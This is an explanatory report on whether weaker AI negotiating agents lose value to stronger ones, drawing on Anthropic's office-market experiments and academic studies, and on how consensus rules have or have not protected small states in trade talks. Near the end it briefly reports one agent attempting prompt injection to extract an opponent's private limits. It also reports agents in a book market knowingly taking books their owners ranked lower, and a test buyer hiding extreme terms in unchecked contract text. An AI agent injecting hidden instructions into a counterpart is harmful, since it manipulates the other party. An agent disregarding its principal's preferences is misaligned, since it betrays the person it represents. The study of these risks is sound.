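# Which negotiation procedures protect weaker parties when AI agents bargain with unequal capability

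## What makes an AI agent the weaker party in a negotiation?

An AI agent is a language model that acts for someone over several steps. In a negotiation, it makes, answers, and accepts or refuses offers on behalf of its principal, the person, firm or state whose interests are at stake. Companies and researchers have begun to put such agents on both sides of a bargain, haggling over things like a bag of rice or a second-hand bicycle. The two agents are seldom equal. One may run on a better model, have more computing time, or act for a principal who can do without a deal. Diplomats have long dealt with similar inequality, because treaty talks bring together countries of one million people and countries of several hundred million, and they have developed procedures meant to protect the weaker ones. Whether those procedures could also protect weaker AI agents depends first on what makes a party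 weak.

### From instructions to a binding deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows the whole cycle on a small scale. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of 100 dollars, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and in what manner. Each agent used its employee's answers as standing instructions. The agents then posted listings in a chat channel, traded offers and counteroffers, and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. One agent listed a folding bicycle at around 75 dollars, another bid 55, citing the repairs it needed, and they settled at 65. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

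A short briefing leaves an agent knowing little about what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees traded books through AI agents, an agent that had chatted with its user for five minutes could tell which of two books the user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to this missing knowledge, and less of it to how the agents traded. An agent could check back with its user to learn more, but Anthropic has not settled how often it should do so, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). The company has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

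Contract law determines whether the result of a negotiation binds the agent's principal. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a model statute for states to enact. Under it, a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed it, its terms may be written as computer code, and the agent's actions count as those of the person who uses it unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An optional article prevents the other side from relying on an agent's action if it knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. This might protect the user of an agent that sells a car for one dollar, but it does not obviously protect the user of an agent that simply bargains badly.

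### What a negotiation protocol fixes

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules for who may propose, in what order and form, what each side sees, and what counts as agreement. Project Deal had almost no such rules. Its agents talked in ordinary language, and the software called on them at random.

Researchers usually fix more of the rules. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave the buyer and seller separate tools for making offers, answering offers and sending messages, so a price mentioned in a message isn't binding. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had both sides name a price simultaneously in each of up to six rounds. Once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) set stricter rules in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*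 Every offer carries a turn number, nobody can move the deadline after the start, and a program checks each message before delivery and sends it back if it breaks a rule.

Small differences in procedure can change the price. With simultaneous bids, a buyer who bids 36 against an ask of 30 pays the midpoint, 33. With alternating offers, the same buyer could have heard the ask first and paid 30. The standards that now carry messages between commercial agents don't address whether the outcome is fair.

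### Surplus, exploitation and the Nash benchmark

Suppose a seller will take no less than 20 for an item and a buyer will pay up to 40. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Each limit depends on the party's fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The seller may have another customer at 20, and the buyer may know a shop that charges 40. The surplus is the total value a deal creates above the fallbacks, here 40 − 20 = 20. A deal at any price between 20 and 40 creates the full surplus, and the price only affects how the two sides split it. At 30 each side gains 10, while at 38 the seller gains 18 and the buyer gains 2.

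The buyer's agent should still accept 38 if nothing better is on offer, since 2 beats nothing. This is why bad deals are hard to spot from the outcome alone: both agents have stayed within their instructions. To call 38 exploitation one needs a benchmark, and the usual one comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Nash's bargaining solution is the deal that makes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. Writing u for what each party gets from the deal and d for its fallback:

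maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), among deals that leave neither party below its fallback.

In the example, the product is (p − 20) × (40 − p), where p is the price. It is 36 at a price of 38, 75 at a price of 25, and reaches its maximum of 100 at a price of 30. The two gains always add up to 20, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. As long as each side's utility rises linearly with money, the solution is therefore the midpoint of the two limits. Exploitation means that a stronger party takes more of the surplus than the stated benchmark gives it, as the seller does at a price of 38 by taking 8 more.

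Why a product, of all things? Nash started from four conditions and showed that only this rule meets them all:

- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- No other available deal would make one party better off without hurting the other.
- Changing the units of either party's utility changes nothing.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves the choice as it was.

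There is also an argument that does not assume fairness at all. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two rational parties who take turns making offers and lose a little with every delay, and in 1982 arrived, as Albayaydh and Zhao note, at essentially the same split. (The match becomes exact when both are equally patient and the offers come in quick succession.)

The formula is also useful for judging AI agents because it depends only on the fallbacks and the possible deals, not on the agents' skill. If agents land far from the Nash price, the cause must be skill, information or the protocol. When those are evened out, models do land close to it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues let each of five models bargain against itself with both limits visible, and average prices fell short of the midpoint by at most 7% of the surplus, which in the example means a price between about 28.6 and 30.

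An exact midpoint is a strict standard for a single deal, so some researchers allow a margin. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tests AI buyers and sellers on 160 tasks, counts a deal as fair and efficient if the product of the two sides' shares of the surplus is at least 0.20, out of a maximum of 0.25. In the example, prices from about 25.5 to 34.5 would pass, and a price of 38 would fail with a score of 0.09. The models in that test reached agreement easily but had much more difficulty reaching equitable agreement.

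The benchmark takes the fallbacks as given, however. If the seller loses its other customer and would now accept 10, the Nash price drops from 30 to 25, and by this standard nobody has been exploited. Fear of failure has a similar effect. If the seller still has its other customer but its utility rises only with the square root of the gain, as it might for someone who badly needs to close, the formula gives about 26.7. Anyone who thinks a needy party deserves a better price has to state and defend a different benchmark.

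### Three kinds of weakness

Small states make up most of the United Nations. The Forum of Small States, an informal group there, has 108 members with populations near or under 10 million (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024, *Small States and the Multilateral System*). Jones and Deere Birkbeck (2011), in *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, gathered the views of more than eighty trade negotiators from thirty small states, most with fewer than 1.5 million people. The negotiators' complaints fall into three groups.

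An AI agent is in a weaker position when the person it represents has a poor fallback if talks fail. Small states face this problem in trade negotiations. A country with a small market has little to offer in return for access to a large one. If talks fail, the large partner loses little, while the small state is badly hurt because small states depend on trade more than any other group of countries. Threats to withdraw aid or trade further reduce what it can expect if it refuses a deal. Donors "can hold us by the necks", one negotiator said. An AI agent is in a similar position when it sells for someone who needs cash by Friday, or negotiates a rental for a tenant whose lease is about to run out. A better model may hide the client's need from the other side, but it cannot remove it.

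Poor bargaining skill can make a party weaker. Many of the negotiators in the same study had no clear strategy and used a narrow range of tactics, and 22 of the 31 interviewed lacked clearly defined priorities. Low pay and poor career prospects drive experienced people out. Small countries can still have skilled negotiators, as Mauritius has kept a stable team of ten seasoned negotiators through several changes of government. Bergemann and colleagues observed leading AI models accepting deals that were worse than no deal and continuing to negotiate when no profitable deal existed. Anthropic's market also had a capability gap, a difference in bargaining skill between agents on different models, which cost the people with the smaller model money.

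**An agent can be weaker because it lacks the capacity to follow the talks.** Small states had on average four officials working full time on trade negotiations in their capitals. Twenty that were members or observers of the World Trade Organization had no permanent mission in Geneva, where it sits. However skilled these officials are, they cannot attend several meetings at once. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that the scarce resource for software is computing power, and that an agent with enough of it can start early, run many negotiations in parallel and keep going for months. An agent with little computing power has to skim long drafts and drop out first. Capacity and skill overlap, since how well an agent negotiates may itself depend on how much computing power its principal buys. As a rough test, an agent lacks capacity if the same model would do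 better with more computing time, and lacks skill if only a better model would help.

A rule that works against one of these weaknesses may do nothing about another. A program that blocks any deal worse than an agent's own fallback would stop the buyer's agent from mistakenly paying 41, but it would still let that agent pay 38 and let the seller whose fallback has dropped to 10 accept 11. Longer breaks between rounds give a one-person delegation time to read the draft, but they don't help a country that will lose its aid if it refuses to sign. If a second customer offers the desperate seller 25, the seller's fallback improves at once, but an agent that concedes too fast will still give away most of the possible gain above 25.

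### Four procedures from treaty talks

Under consensus, a meeting adopts a text when no party present formally objects. Unanimity is stricter and requires every party to vote yes.

In bloc negotiation, a group of parties agrees on a position in a private meeting, called a caucus, and then negotiates for it together. More than sixty small states, led by Singapore, worked as a coalition on the Pact for the Future, which the United Nations adopted in 2024.

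A single negotiating text is one document that a third party drafts and then revises in response to criticism from all sides. The drafter may be the chair of the talks or the secretariat (the permanent staff that serves the negotiation). Small states often seek the chair, and Lupel and colleagues suggest they are well placed for it because others may find them less threatening.

Limits on agenda control restrict who may decide what the parties discuss and when. They also restrict who may be the proposer, the party with the right to put an offer up for decision.

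### Where the comparison with states is loose

In this comparison, the state corresponds to the principal and the diplomat to the AI agent. Many small states have all three weaknesses together, because a poor country has bad alternatives and few delegates for much the same reasons. With AI agents, one weakness can occur without the others. In two of its four runs, Anthropic randomly gave each person either the stronger or the weaker model, with equal probability, and a tenant with nowhere else to go could still use the best model on the market.

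Shahidi and colleagues point out that anyone can copy software at negligible cost. A small firm that can pay for the computing can run fifty copies of its agent, so it can fix a shortage of capacity much more easily than a small state, which cannot quickly add a fifth trade official. Copying also causes problems for any procedure that counts parties. States are few and well known, but one principal could enter a negotiation under many names unless somebody verifies identities.

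Opposing agents may also share an underlying model. In Project Deal, every agent on both sides ran on a version of Claude. Delegates from rival countries have nothing like this in common. If a bloc of ten agents shares a model, all ten may make the same mistake. An agent's loyalty is also less certain than a trade minister's. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the book market, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their own person had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Agents can work for longer than people and absorb large bodies of information at once, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges that they also make things up.

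The difference that matters most for procedure is that software can block an agent's forbidden message before it arrives, whereas the chair of talks between governments cannot stop a delegate from making threats in the corridor. However, software can only check what the rules put into a checkable form. In a small safety test in *From Chats to Markets*, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added extreme terms, such as a century of refunds at the buyer's sole discretion, to the free-text part of the contract, which the format rules could not check.

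## How much do stronger AI agents take from weaker ones?

The best measurement so far comes from Project Deal, because its goods were real and chance decided who got the better agent. Anthropic ran four copies of its office market side by side, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know that the model varied. If Opus users did better than Haiku users, the model is the likely reason, because random assignment should have given the two groups similar belongings and similarly shrewd owners.

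### A few dollars on a twelve-dollar item

The table gives Anthropic's estimates of what a person gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
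| Price received as seller, same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price of the goods was 12 dollars and the mean was about 20. The seller's advantage was 22% of the median price, and the buyer's was 20%. Anthropic calculated these advantages by comparing prices for the same item under different pairings of agents, using the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. A cruder comparison, which ignores the buyer's model, gives a larger seller's advantage. In the two mixed runs, 44 items sold once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, and they sold for 3.64 dollars more with Opus.

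The gap can be much larger in single cases. The folding bicycle that sold for 65 dollars in the all-Opus market went for 38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Opus asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby and got 65 after several interested agents bid up the price, while Haiku asked for 40 and settled for 35. These gaps are about ten times the average, so they illustrate how a weak agent can lose money but are poor evidence of how much it usually loses.

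Anthropic also reports that deals averaged $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 effect of a weaker buyer's agent in the item-by-item comparison, probably because the two kinds of pairing traded different goods. Anthropic concedes that even the item-by-item figures may be somewhat high, because models were assigned at random but deals were not. An Opus agent may have pursued better opportunities.

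The deals that Haiku users missed may well matter more than the prices they got. In the run whose deals Anthropic honored, the average person took part in five or six deals. A Haiku user who missed two of them lost all the value those two would have brought. This is not exploitation in the sense used earlier, because either no deal took place or somebody else made it. A rule that limits how much the stronger side may take would not help a person whose agent fails to find a partner.

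The prices also don't show what share of the surplus changed hands. If a lamp that sold for $12 was worth $15 to its buyer and $10 to its seller, the surplus was $5, and an extra $2.68 for the seller is more than half of it. If the lamp was worth $30 to the buyer, the surplus was $20, and the same $2.68 is about 13 percent of it. We can't tell which case is more typical without knowing the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept, and most owners of second-hand goods have only a vague idea of their own limit.

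### Why the losers did not notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale of 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These close averages are only limited evidence that the deals were equally fair. Anthropic describes the scale as running from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, ratings from disadvantaged buyers and sellers would partly cancel out in the average.

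The other survey answers were similar, though. Opus users were only slightly more satisfied with their deals, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also asked people to rank the four sets of deals their agents had made for them. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus deals and 11 preferred the Haiku deals. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The survey therefore leaves room for a modest difference in how people felt, but it rules out a widespread sense of having lost out.

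These participants could compare four results side by side, which no customer in a real market can do. An ordinary user would see only one price for a used bicycle, with no going rate to compare it with, and would never hear about the deals the agent failed to make. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on the weaker party to object. Requiring consensus, for example, does not protect a party that stays silent because it thinks it got a fair deal.

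Telling a weaker agent to be tougher probably doesn't make up the difference. Some participants tried this, including one who told Claude to negotiate hard and to lowball at first. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about 6 dollars more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. After allowing for that, Anthropic found an advantage of about a dollar, too small to tell from zero. Aggressive buyers saved nothing. The agents could follow instructions, and one spent the whole week talking like a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its owner had asked it to, so disobedience probably doesn't explain the result.

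### Replaying a market dozens of times

In Project Swap, a book market, employees in six offices each sent an agent onto a trading floor. Because luck can heavily affect one week of trading, Anthropic re-ran every floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

This time, agents told to be hard and unsparing had a small edge, according to a Financial Times story relayed in 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). This fits with the earlier result, because dozens of replays can reveal an effect that a single week of deals would hide. Other researchers have seen larger effects, and Anthropic notes a tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects how the agents perform. Changing an agent's instructions is free, but on the evidence from these two markets it isn't enough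 to close the gap between weaker and stronger agents, so protection will have to come mostly from access to better models or from the rules of the negotiation.

The book market also gave Anthropic a better way to measure success. Each participant ranked ten books, so Anthropic could score a trade by how much the agent's owner wanted the book they received, which prices can't show. An agent may bargain well for a book its owner doesn't want, so a longer interview might have helped some participants more than a better model.

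### Larger gains, less evenly shared

Anthropic compared two models from one company. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied the gap over a wider range, running more than 5,000 games with more than 30 models. The games covered item allocation, treaty bargaining, and participatory budgeting, in which agents decide which shared projects to fund. The researchers varied the agents' capability, their number (up to ten), and how far their interests conflicted.

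Capability was measured by ratings from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The ratings measure how much people like a model's answers, which is related to bargaining skill but not the same as it.

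More capable agents increased the two sides' combined gain, but they also extracted more from weaker opponents. For example, suppose two weak agents find a deal with a surplus of 12 and split it evenly, so each principal gains 6. A stronger agent then replaces one of them, spots a trade that both had missed, and raises the surplus to 20. If it keeps 13, the weaker side gets 7, which is more than before but less than the 10 it would get from an even split. If it keeps 15, the weaker side gets 5, which is less than it got against an equally weak opponent.

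Zhang and colleagues found that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so outcomes like the 15–5 split are a real possibility. They also place the point where play turns from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models. Anyone trying to protect weaker parties has to decide whether to protect their share of the gains or the amount they receive. Slowing down the stronger agent could make the division more equal and still leave the weaker party with less, if doing so also prevents the better trade.

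### Measuring exploitation against a fair share

A Princeton senior thesis with the same title and three similar games, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), describes an exploitation index. The index compares what an agent obtained with what a fairness rule would have given it in the same game. For item allocation and diplomatic accords, the rule is Nash's bargaining solution, which gives each side 10 in the example above. An agent that keeps 13 exceeds its fair share by 3, or 15% of the surplus. Unlike a plain comparison of payoffs, the index doesn't count a high payoff as exploitation when a fair deal would have given the agent as much.

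Participatory budgeting needs a different rule because the parties share the cost of projects that benefit all of them. The thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays in proportion to what a little more of the project is worth to it. If an extra kilometer of cycle path is worth twice as much to one district as to another, the first district should pay two thirds of the cost. An agent that negotiates this share down to half takes the equivalent of a sixth of the cost from the other district, even though an equal split sounds fair.

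Computing the index requires knowing what each party truly values. Researchers know this because they assign the values themselves. In a real market, the principals keep this information private, often for good reason, so a platform could not simply compute the index and cancel the deals that score badly.

### Does treaty bargaining protect the weak?

Two accounts disagree about how treaty bargaining fares when agents differ in capability. Zhang and colleagues report that it remained more stable than the other two games. The Princeton thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in diplomatic accords and item allocation. In participatory budgeting, failures to coordinate mattered more than exploitation, especially when money was scarce.

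A stable outcome can still be unfair to the weaker agent. In a made-up example, the stronger agent might take 10% more than its fair share in treaty bargaining whether its lead in skill is small or large, while in budgeting the excess might vary between 0 and 20%. The treaty game would be more stable, but the weaker agent would still get less than its fair share in every round. On this reading, partly closing the skill gap helps a weaker agent less in treaty talks than in budgeting, and falling further behind also hurts it less.

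The budgeting result may be worse than it looks. If the agents fail to agree on any project, there is no surplus for the stronger one to take, so the index measures little even though both principals get nothing. The games are also hard to rank against each other because one benchmark measures an excess over a Nash share and the other measures a shortfall in a Lindahl payment. The two works may also use different models and versions of the games.

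Both findings fit best if exploitation is common in the treaty game but depends less on the exact size of the capability gap than in the other games. That would still be encouraging for anyone designing a procedure, because it would mean that the form of a negotiation affects how much an advantage in skill matters. But it is weak support for any particular rule, because the three games differ in what the parties divide and how they value it, as well as in procedure. The gap may matter less in the treaty game for reasons unrelated to its rules.

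### More thinking time is no dependable remedy

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much text a model may write to itself while reasoning before it acts. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve bargaining results. By the rough test given earlier, then, the weaker agents in these games seem mostly to lack skill, not capacity. (The result says less about an agent that has to follow twenty negotiations at once or read a 300-page draft, where computing time might well be what runs out.)

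*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests a reason why extra thinking time is of limited help. In its experiments on bargaining over several issues, agents often worked out early and correctly what the other side wanted, but made little use of this. A skilled negotiator who learns that the buyer needs fast delivery will offer it in return for a higher price. The agents instead tended to make concessions without requiring anything in return.

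### How much depends on who sells and who proposes

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provided early evidence that capability gaps cost money. In its experiments, nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen series bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each pairing covered 50 products at five buyer budgets, ranging from a fifth above the retail price to a fifth below the seller's wholesale cost. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

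OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 got the worst. As sellers, most models earned about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. These multiples exaggerate the gap in bargaining power because they use the weakest seller as the baseline and because total profit also depends on how many deals a model closes. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had the highest profit rate but closed too few deals to earn much, while GPT-3.5 closed many deals at low margins.

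Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test.

In the simulated shop, the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In Anthropic's market, the two roles mattered about equally ($2.68 against $2.45). One possible explanation is that only the seller in the simulated shop knew how low the price could go. A capable seller could exploit that knowledge, while even a capable buyer had to guess. If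 that is right, a rule about what each side must disclose could change how much advantage a better model gives.

Buyer agents with large budgets settled sooner and paid more for the same products than those with tight budgets, even though all of them had instructions to get the lowest price. Some agents also overspent their budgets or sold below cost.

Newer models showed the same kind of inequality later in 2025. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on three negotiation games. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had designed the games in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* for an earlier generation of models. In the buyer–seller game, the seller's minimum price was 40 and the buyer's maximum was 60, and each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents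 both as buyer and as seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores almost as well as GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

The last result suggests that two models with nearly equal ratings on ordinary tasks, such as LMArena's, can bargain very differently, so a person who picks an agent by its general reputation may end up with a poor negotiator. The company that provides a model can matter too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on bargaining in supply chains, links a model's capability mainly to the size of the joint gain and its provider to how the two sides divide it.

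The ultimatum game shows how skill combines with position. One agent, the proposer, starts with the whole pot and must offer the other a share. They can talk for several turns, but both get nothing if they fail to agree, so the Nash benchmark is an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 when proposing to GPT-4.1 mini. If the pot was 100, the usual size in this game, the weaker agent averaged less than 17.

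Part of this gap comes from the rules of the game. A responder who faces a final offer gains by accepting anything above zero, so the proposer has an advantage no matter who plays. But Gemini also earned noticeably more as proposer than other models did in that role, and this part of the gap does reflect skill. Gemini also did well when it moved first in a resource-exchange game. Ríos and colleagues scored that game by each side's net gain in items, so every item one agent gained was one the other lost.

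Even two copies of the same model did not always split the surplus evenly. When Ríos and colleagues let models bargain against themselves, the seller got the larger share if the surplus was small and the buyer did if it was large. The advantage switched at a surplus of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that self-play ended close to the midpoint, but in their setup both sides could see each other's limits. So when limits are private, some of the distance from the Nash price comes from the roles and would remain if everyone used the same model. Researchers who compare one strong seller with one weak buyer, and never swap their roles, will mistake this effect for a capability gap.

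### Will the gap close as models improve?

Newer models have replaced most of those used in these experiments, so the exact figures are already out of date. It is less clear whether the pattern will last. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes an analysis of bargaining among five leading models. Yale publicized the analysis in December 2026, but its announcement doesn't name the models or say which one won.

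It is reasonable to expect the gap to shrink as weaker agents improve. Once an agent knows its own limits, recognizes a bad offer and can wait for a better one, a more skilled opponent has less to exploit. Noughts and crosses is an extreme example, since even a grandmaster can't beat a careful child. If bargaining is at all like this, weaker agents only need to reach a certain level of skill, after which they will lose little when the strongest agents improve further.

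So far the experiments give this view little support. Ríos and colleagues expected strong models to settle on similar strategies if better reasoning led to rational play. Instead, the models' strategies remained distinct, and final prices still followed opening offers closely. Zhang and colleagues found that extraction increased with capability up to the frontier models, so exploitation can't simply be a defect that newer models no longer have.

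Neither finding shows what happens when all agents improve together. Ríos and colleagues compared models available at about the same time, so their results don't show whether the difference will be smaller in the next generation. The outcome depends on what determines how much the stronger agent takes. If only the gap between the two agents matters, equal progress leaves the weaker one no better or worse off. If the weaker agent's own level matters most, the problem fades as cheap models improve. If the stronger agent's level matters most, the problem grows. The crossover that Zhang and colleagues place within the frontier fits the last possibility somewhat better, but a proper test would need to hold the gap fixed while raising both agents' capability.

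The effect of better models also depends on who gets to use them. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job and rental contracts. According to 凤凰网, she thinks good agents could give professional bargaining skill to people who never had the time to learn it or the money to hire someone. But if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources, she expects them to add to the advantages those people already have.

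Simulated prices are less of a problem with AI agents than with human subjects, because a person in a laboratory may not bother to haggle over play money, while a language model told to get the best price will. But the experiments can't reproduce how principals behave when real money is involved. Someone selling a house would probably pay for a better agent, brief it for longer than ten minutes and read the contract before signing, all of which Project Deal excluded. There is no good reason to expect a 22% advantage on a 12-dollar item to carry over to a 400,000-dollar house.

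Stronger agents may take more in commercial markets than they did in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's participants were colleagues, one of whom asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. A company that negotiates thousands of contracts a month has reason to train its agent specifically to win them. Its agent may also use tactics that ordinary bargaining tests leave out. In one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent tried to get its opponent to reveal private information through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the other agent will follow them. An agent that reveals its principal's lowest acceptable price this way can lose nearly the whole surplus, however well it bargains otherwise.

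## Has consensus protected small states in treaty talks?

Any party to a consensus decision can stop it by objecting, so the weakest state formally has as much power as the strongest. Small states have relied on this in trade and climate talks for decades. The rule has helped them most when they could accept a failed negotiation, and least when they badly needed a treaty or the stronger side could leave and make a new one.

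### Silence counts as agreement

When delegates have finished working on a text, the chair presents it to the full meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the chair brings down the gavel and the text becomes the meeting's decision without a vote. A delegation that dislikes the text but can accept it stays quiet, and may state its doubts for the record afterward.

Unanimity is a stricter requirement than consensus. Suppose a body has 100 members, 70 of them attend, 40 like a proposal and 30 don't care. The proposal passes by consensus because nobody in the room objects, but it fails under unanimity because 60 members didn't say yes.

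*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) gives the fullest account of how this works in practice, covering the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the treaty it grew out of, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. Under the WTO's founding agreement, an objection counts only if the member making it is present at the meeting, which is hard on small delegations. Most poor and weak countries have only two or three professional staff in Geneva, according to *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO* (Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd, 2011), and many technical meetings overlap.

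Silence can also have legal consequences. Steinberg explains that a government that lets a draft pass may later face the argument that it has accepted the text and can no longer oppose it. To use its veto, a small state has to read the draft, spot the harmful clause, and have someone with instructions in the room when the draft is discussed. Consensus does nothing about a lack of capacity and little about a lack of skill, two of the three kinds of weakness described earlier, so any protection it gives has to come from the power to refuse.

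### Why a veto should help

The argument for consensus is that if every state can block a deal, the others have to find out what each one needs and put enough of it into the text. A government that would lose from the deal will object, so any deal that passes should leave no state worse off. A government can also hold out against a deal that would benefit it a little and its partners a lot. Steinberg points to laboratory experiments in which people often turned down a gain because the split was unfair, and developing countries have often blocked trade decisions on similar grounds.

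Consensus worked as intended at the opening of the Kennedy Round, a set of tariff negotiations in the 1960s. In late 1961 the GATT's members assigned the preparatory work to three committees, on tariffs, agriculture and trade preferences for poorer countries. A year later none had made progress, and the committee on preferences had split between rich and poor countries. The United States then changed its position and accepted that all three subjects had to go forward together. Ministers launched the round by consensus in May 1963. Poorer countries got their subject onto the agenda because the round could not start without their agreement.

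However, the GATT seems to have adopted consensus to protect its stronger members rather than its weaker ones. The 1947 treaty gave each country one vote. In the late 1950s developing countries began to join in large numbers, and together they could have outvoted the industrialized members. The most common explanation, Steinberg reports, is that this prospect led to the practice of consensus, which has governed nearly all decisions since 1959. American officials considered giving larger countries more votes but thought they could never agree on a formula that would keep developing countries in the organization, and they did not want to alienate those countries during the Cold War. Some also thought formal weighting was unnecessary because the United States already had so much influence over how others voted.

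### Law-based and power-based bargaining

Steinberg distinguishes two ways of bargaining under the same rule. In law-based bargaining, a state's power comes from its procedural rights, above all the right to block. States take the rules seriously, and the results are roughly balanced. In power-based bargaining, states follow the same procedure but use outside resources to change what others will accept. He calls this "invisible weighting" because the outcome looks as though the large states had extra votes, although every state formally counts the same.

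In trade, the main outside resource is the size of a country's market. If two countries each open their markets to another billion dollars of the other's goods, the added exports equal 10% of annual output for an economy of 10 billion dollars and 0.01% for an economy of 10 trillion. The small country's government has far more to gain from the deal, and far more to fear if the large one threatens to close its market. In 1994 the United States and the European Community (now the European Union) together took about 40% of the world's imports.

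A large state can use this advantage to offer a reluctant government something it wants on another subject, or to threaten it. In Steinberg's view, the strongest threat is to leave the organization that cannot agree and settle the matter elsewhere. In the early 1980s, the United States and the European Community failed to get the majority they needed for stronger patent and copyright rules in the UN's intellectual property organization. They moved the subject to the GATT and had their agreement by 1994.

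Steinberg finds that trade rounds have tended to begin with law-based bargaining and end with power-based bargaining. Opening a round takes only a vague mandate that lists nearly everybody's wishes, and large states give way easily because nothing in it binds them yet. In the years that follow, officials in Washington and Brussels write most of the successful proposals. They discuss these with each other, then with other rich countries, and then in closed meetings of twenty to thirty-five delegations. Proposals from weak countries tend to fail in committee, even when the opening mandate mentions them. States settle the binding law at the end of the round, when the large states decide how much pressure to use.

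Powerful states don't always threaten to make a separate agreement when weaker states can block consensus. As the Tokyo Round neared its end in 1978, developing countries realized that the new codes on subsidies and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) needed their consent in practice, because the GATT's staff could not administer a code without a consensus. They used this to win the benefits of both codes without having to sign either. By 1990, only 13 of more than 75 developing members had accepted the subsidies code. Some American negotiators had wanted to threaten a separate, deeper trade agreement among rich countries, but the State Department stopped them because it did not want to drive poorer countries toward the Soviet side.

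This is probably the best evidence in the study that a veto can protect weak states. The developing countries had the same right to object in 1979 as they did fifteen years later, but in 1979 it protected them because the United States had a reason outside trade not to walk away.

### How the United States and Europe closed the Uruguay Round

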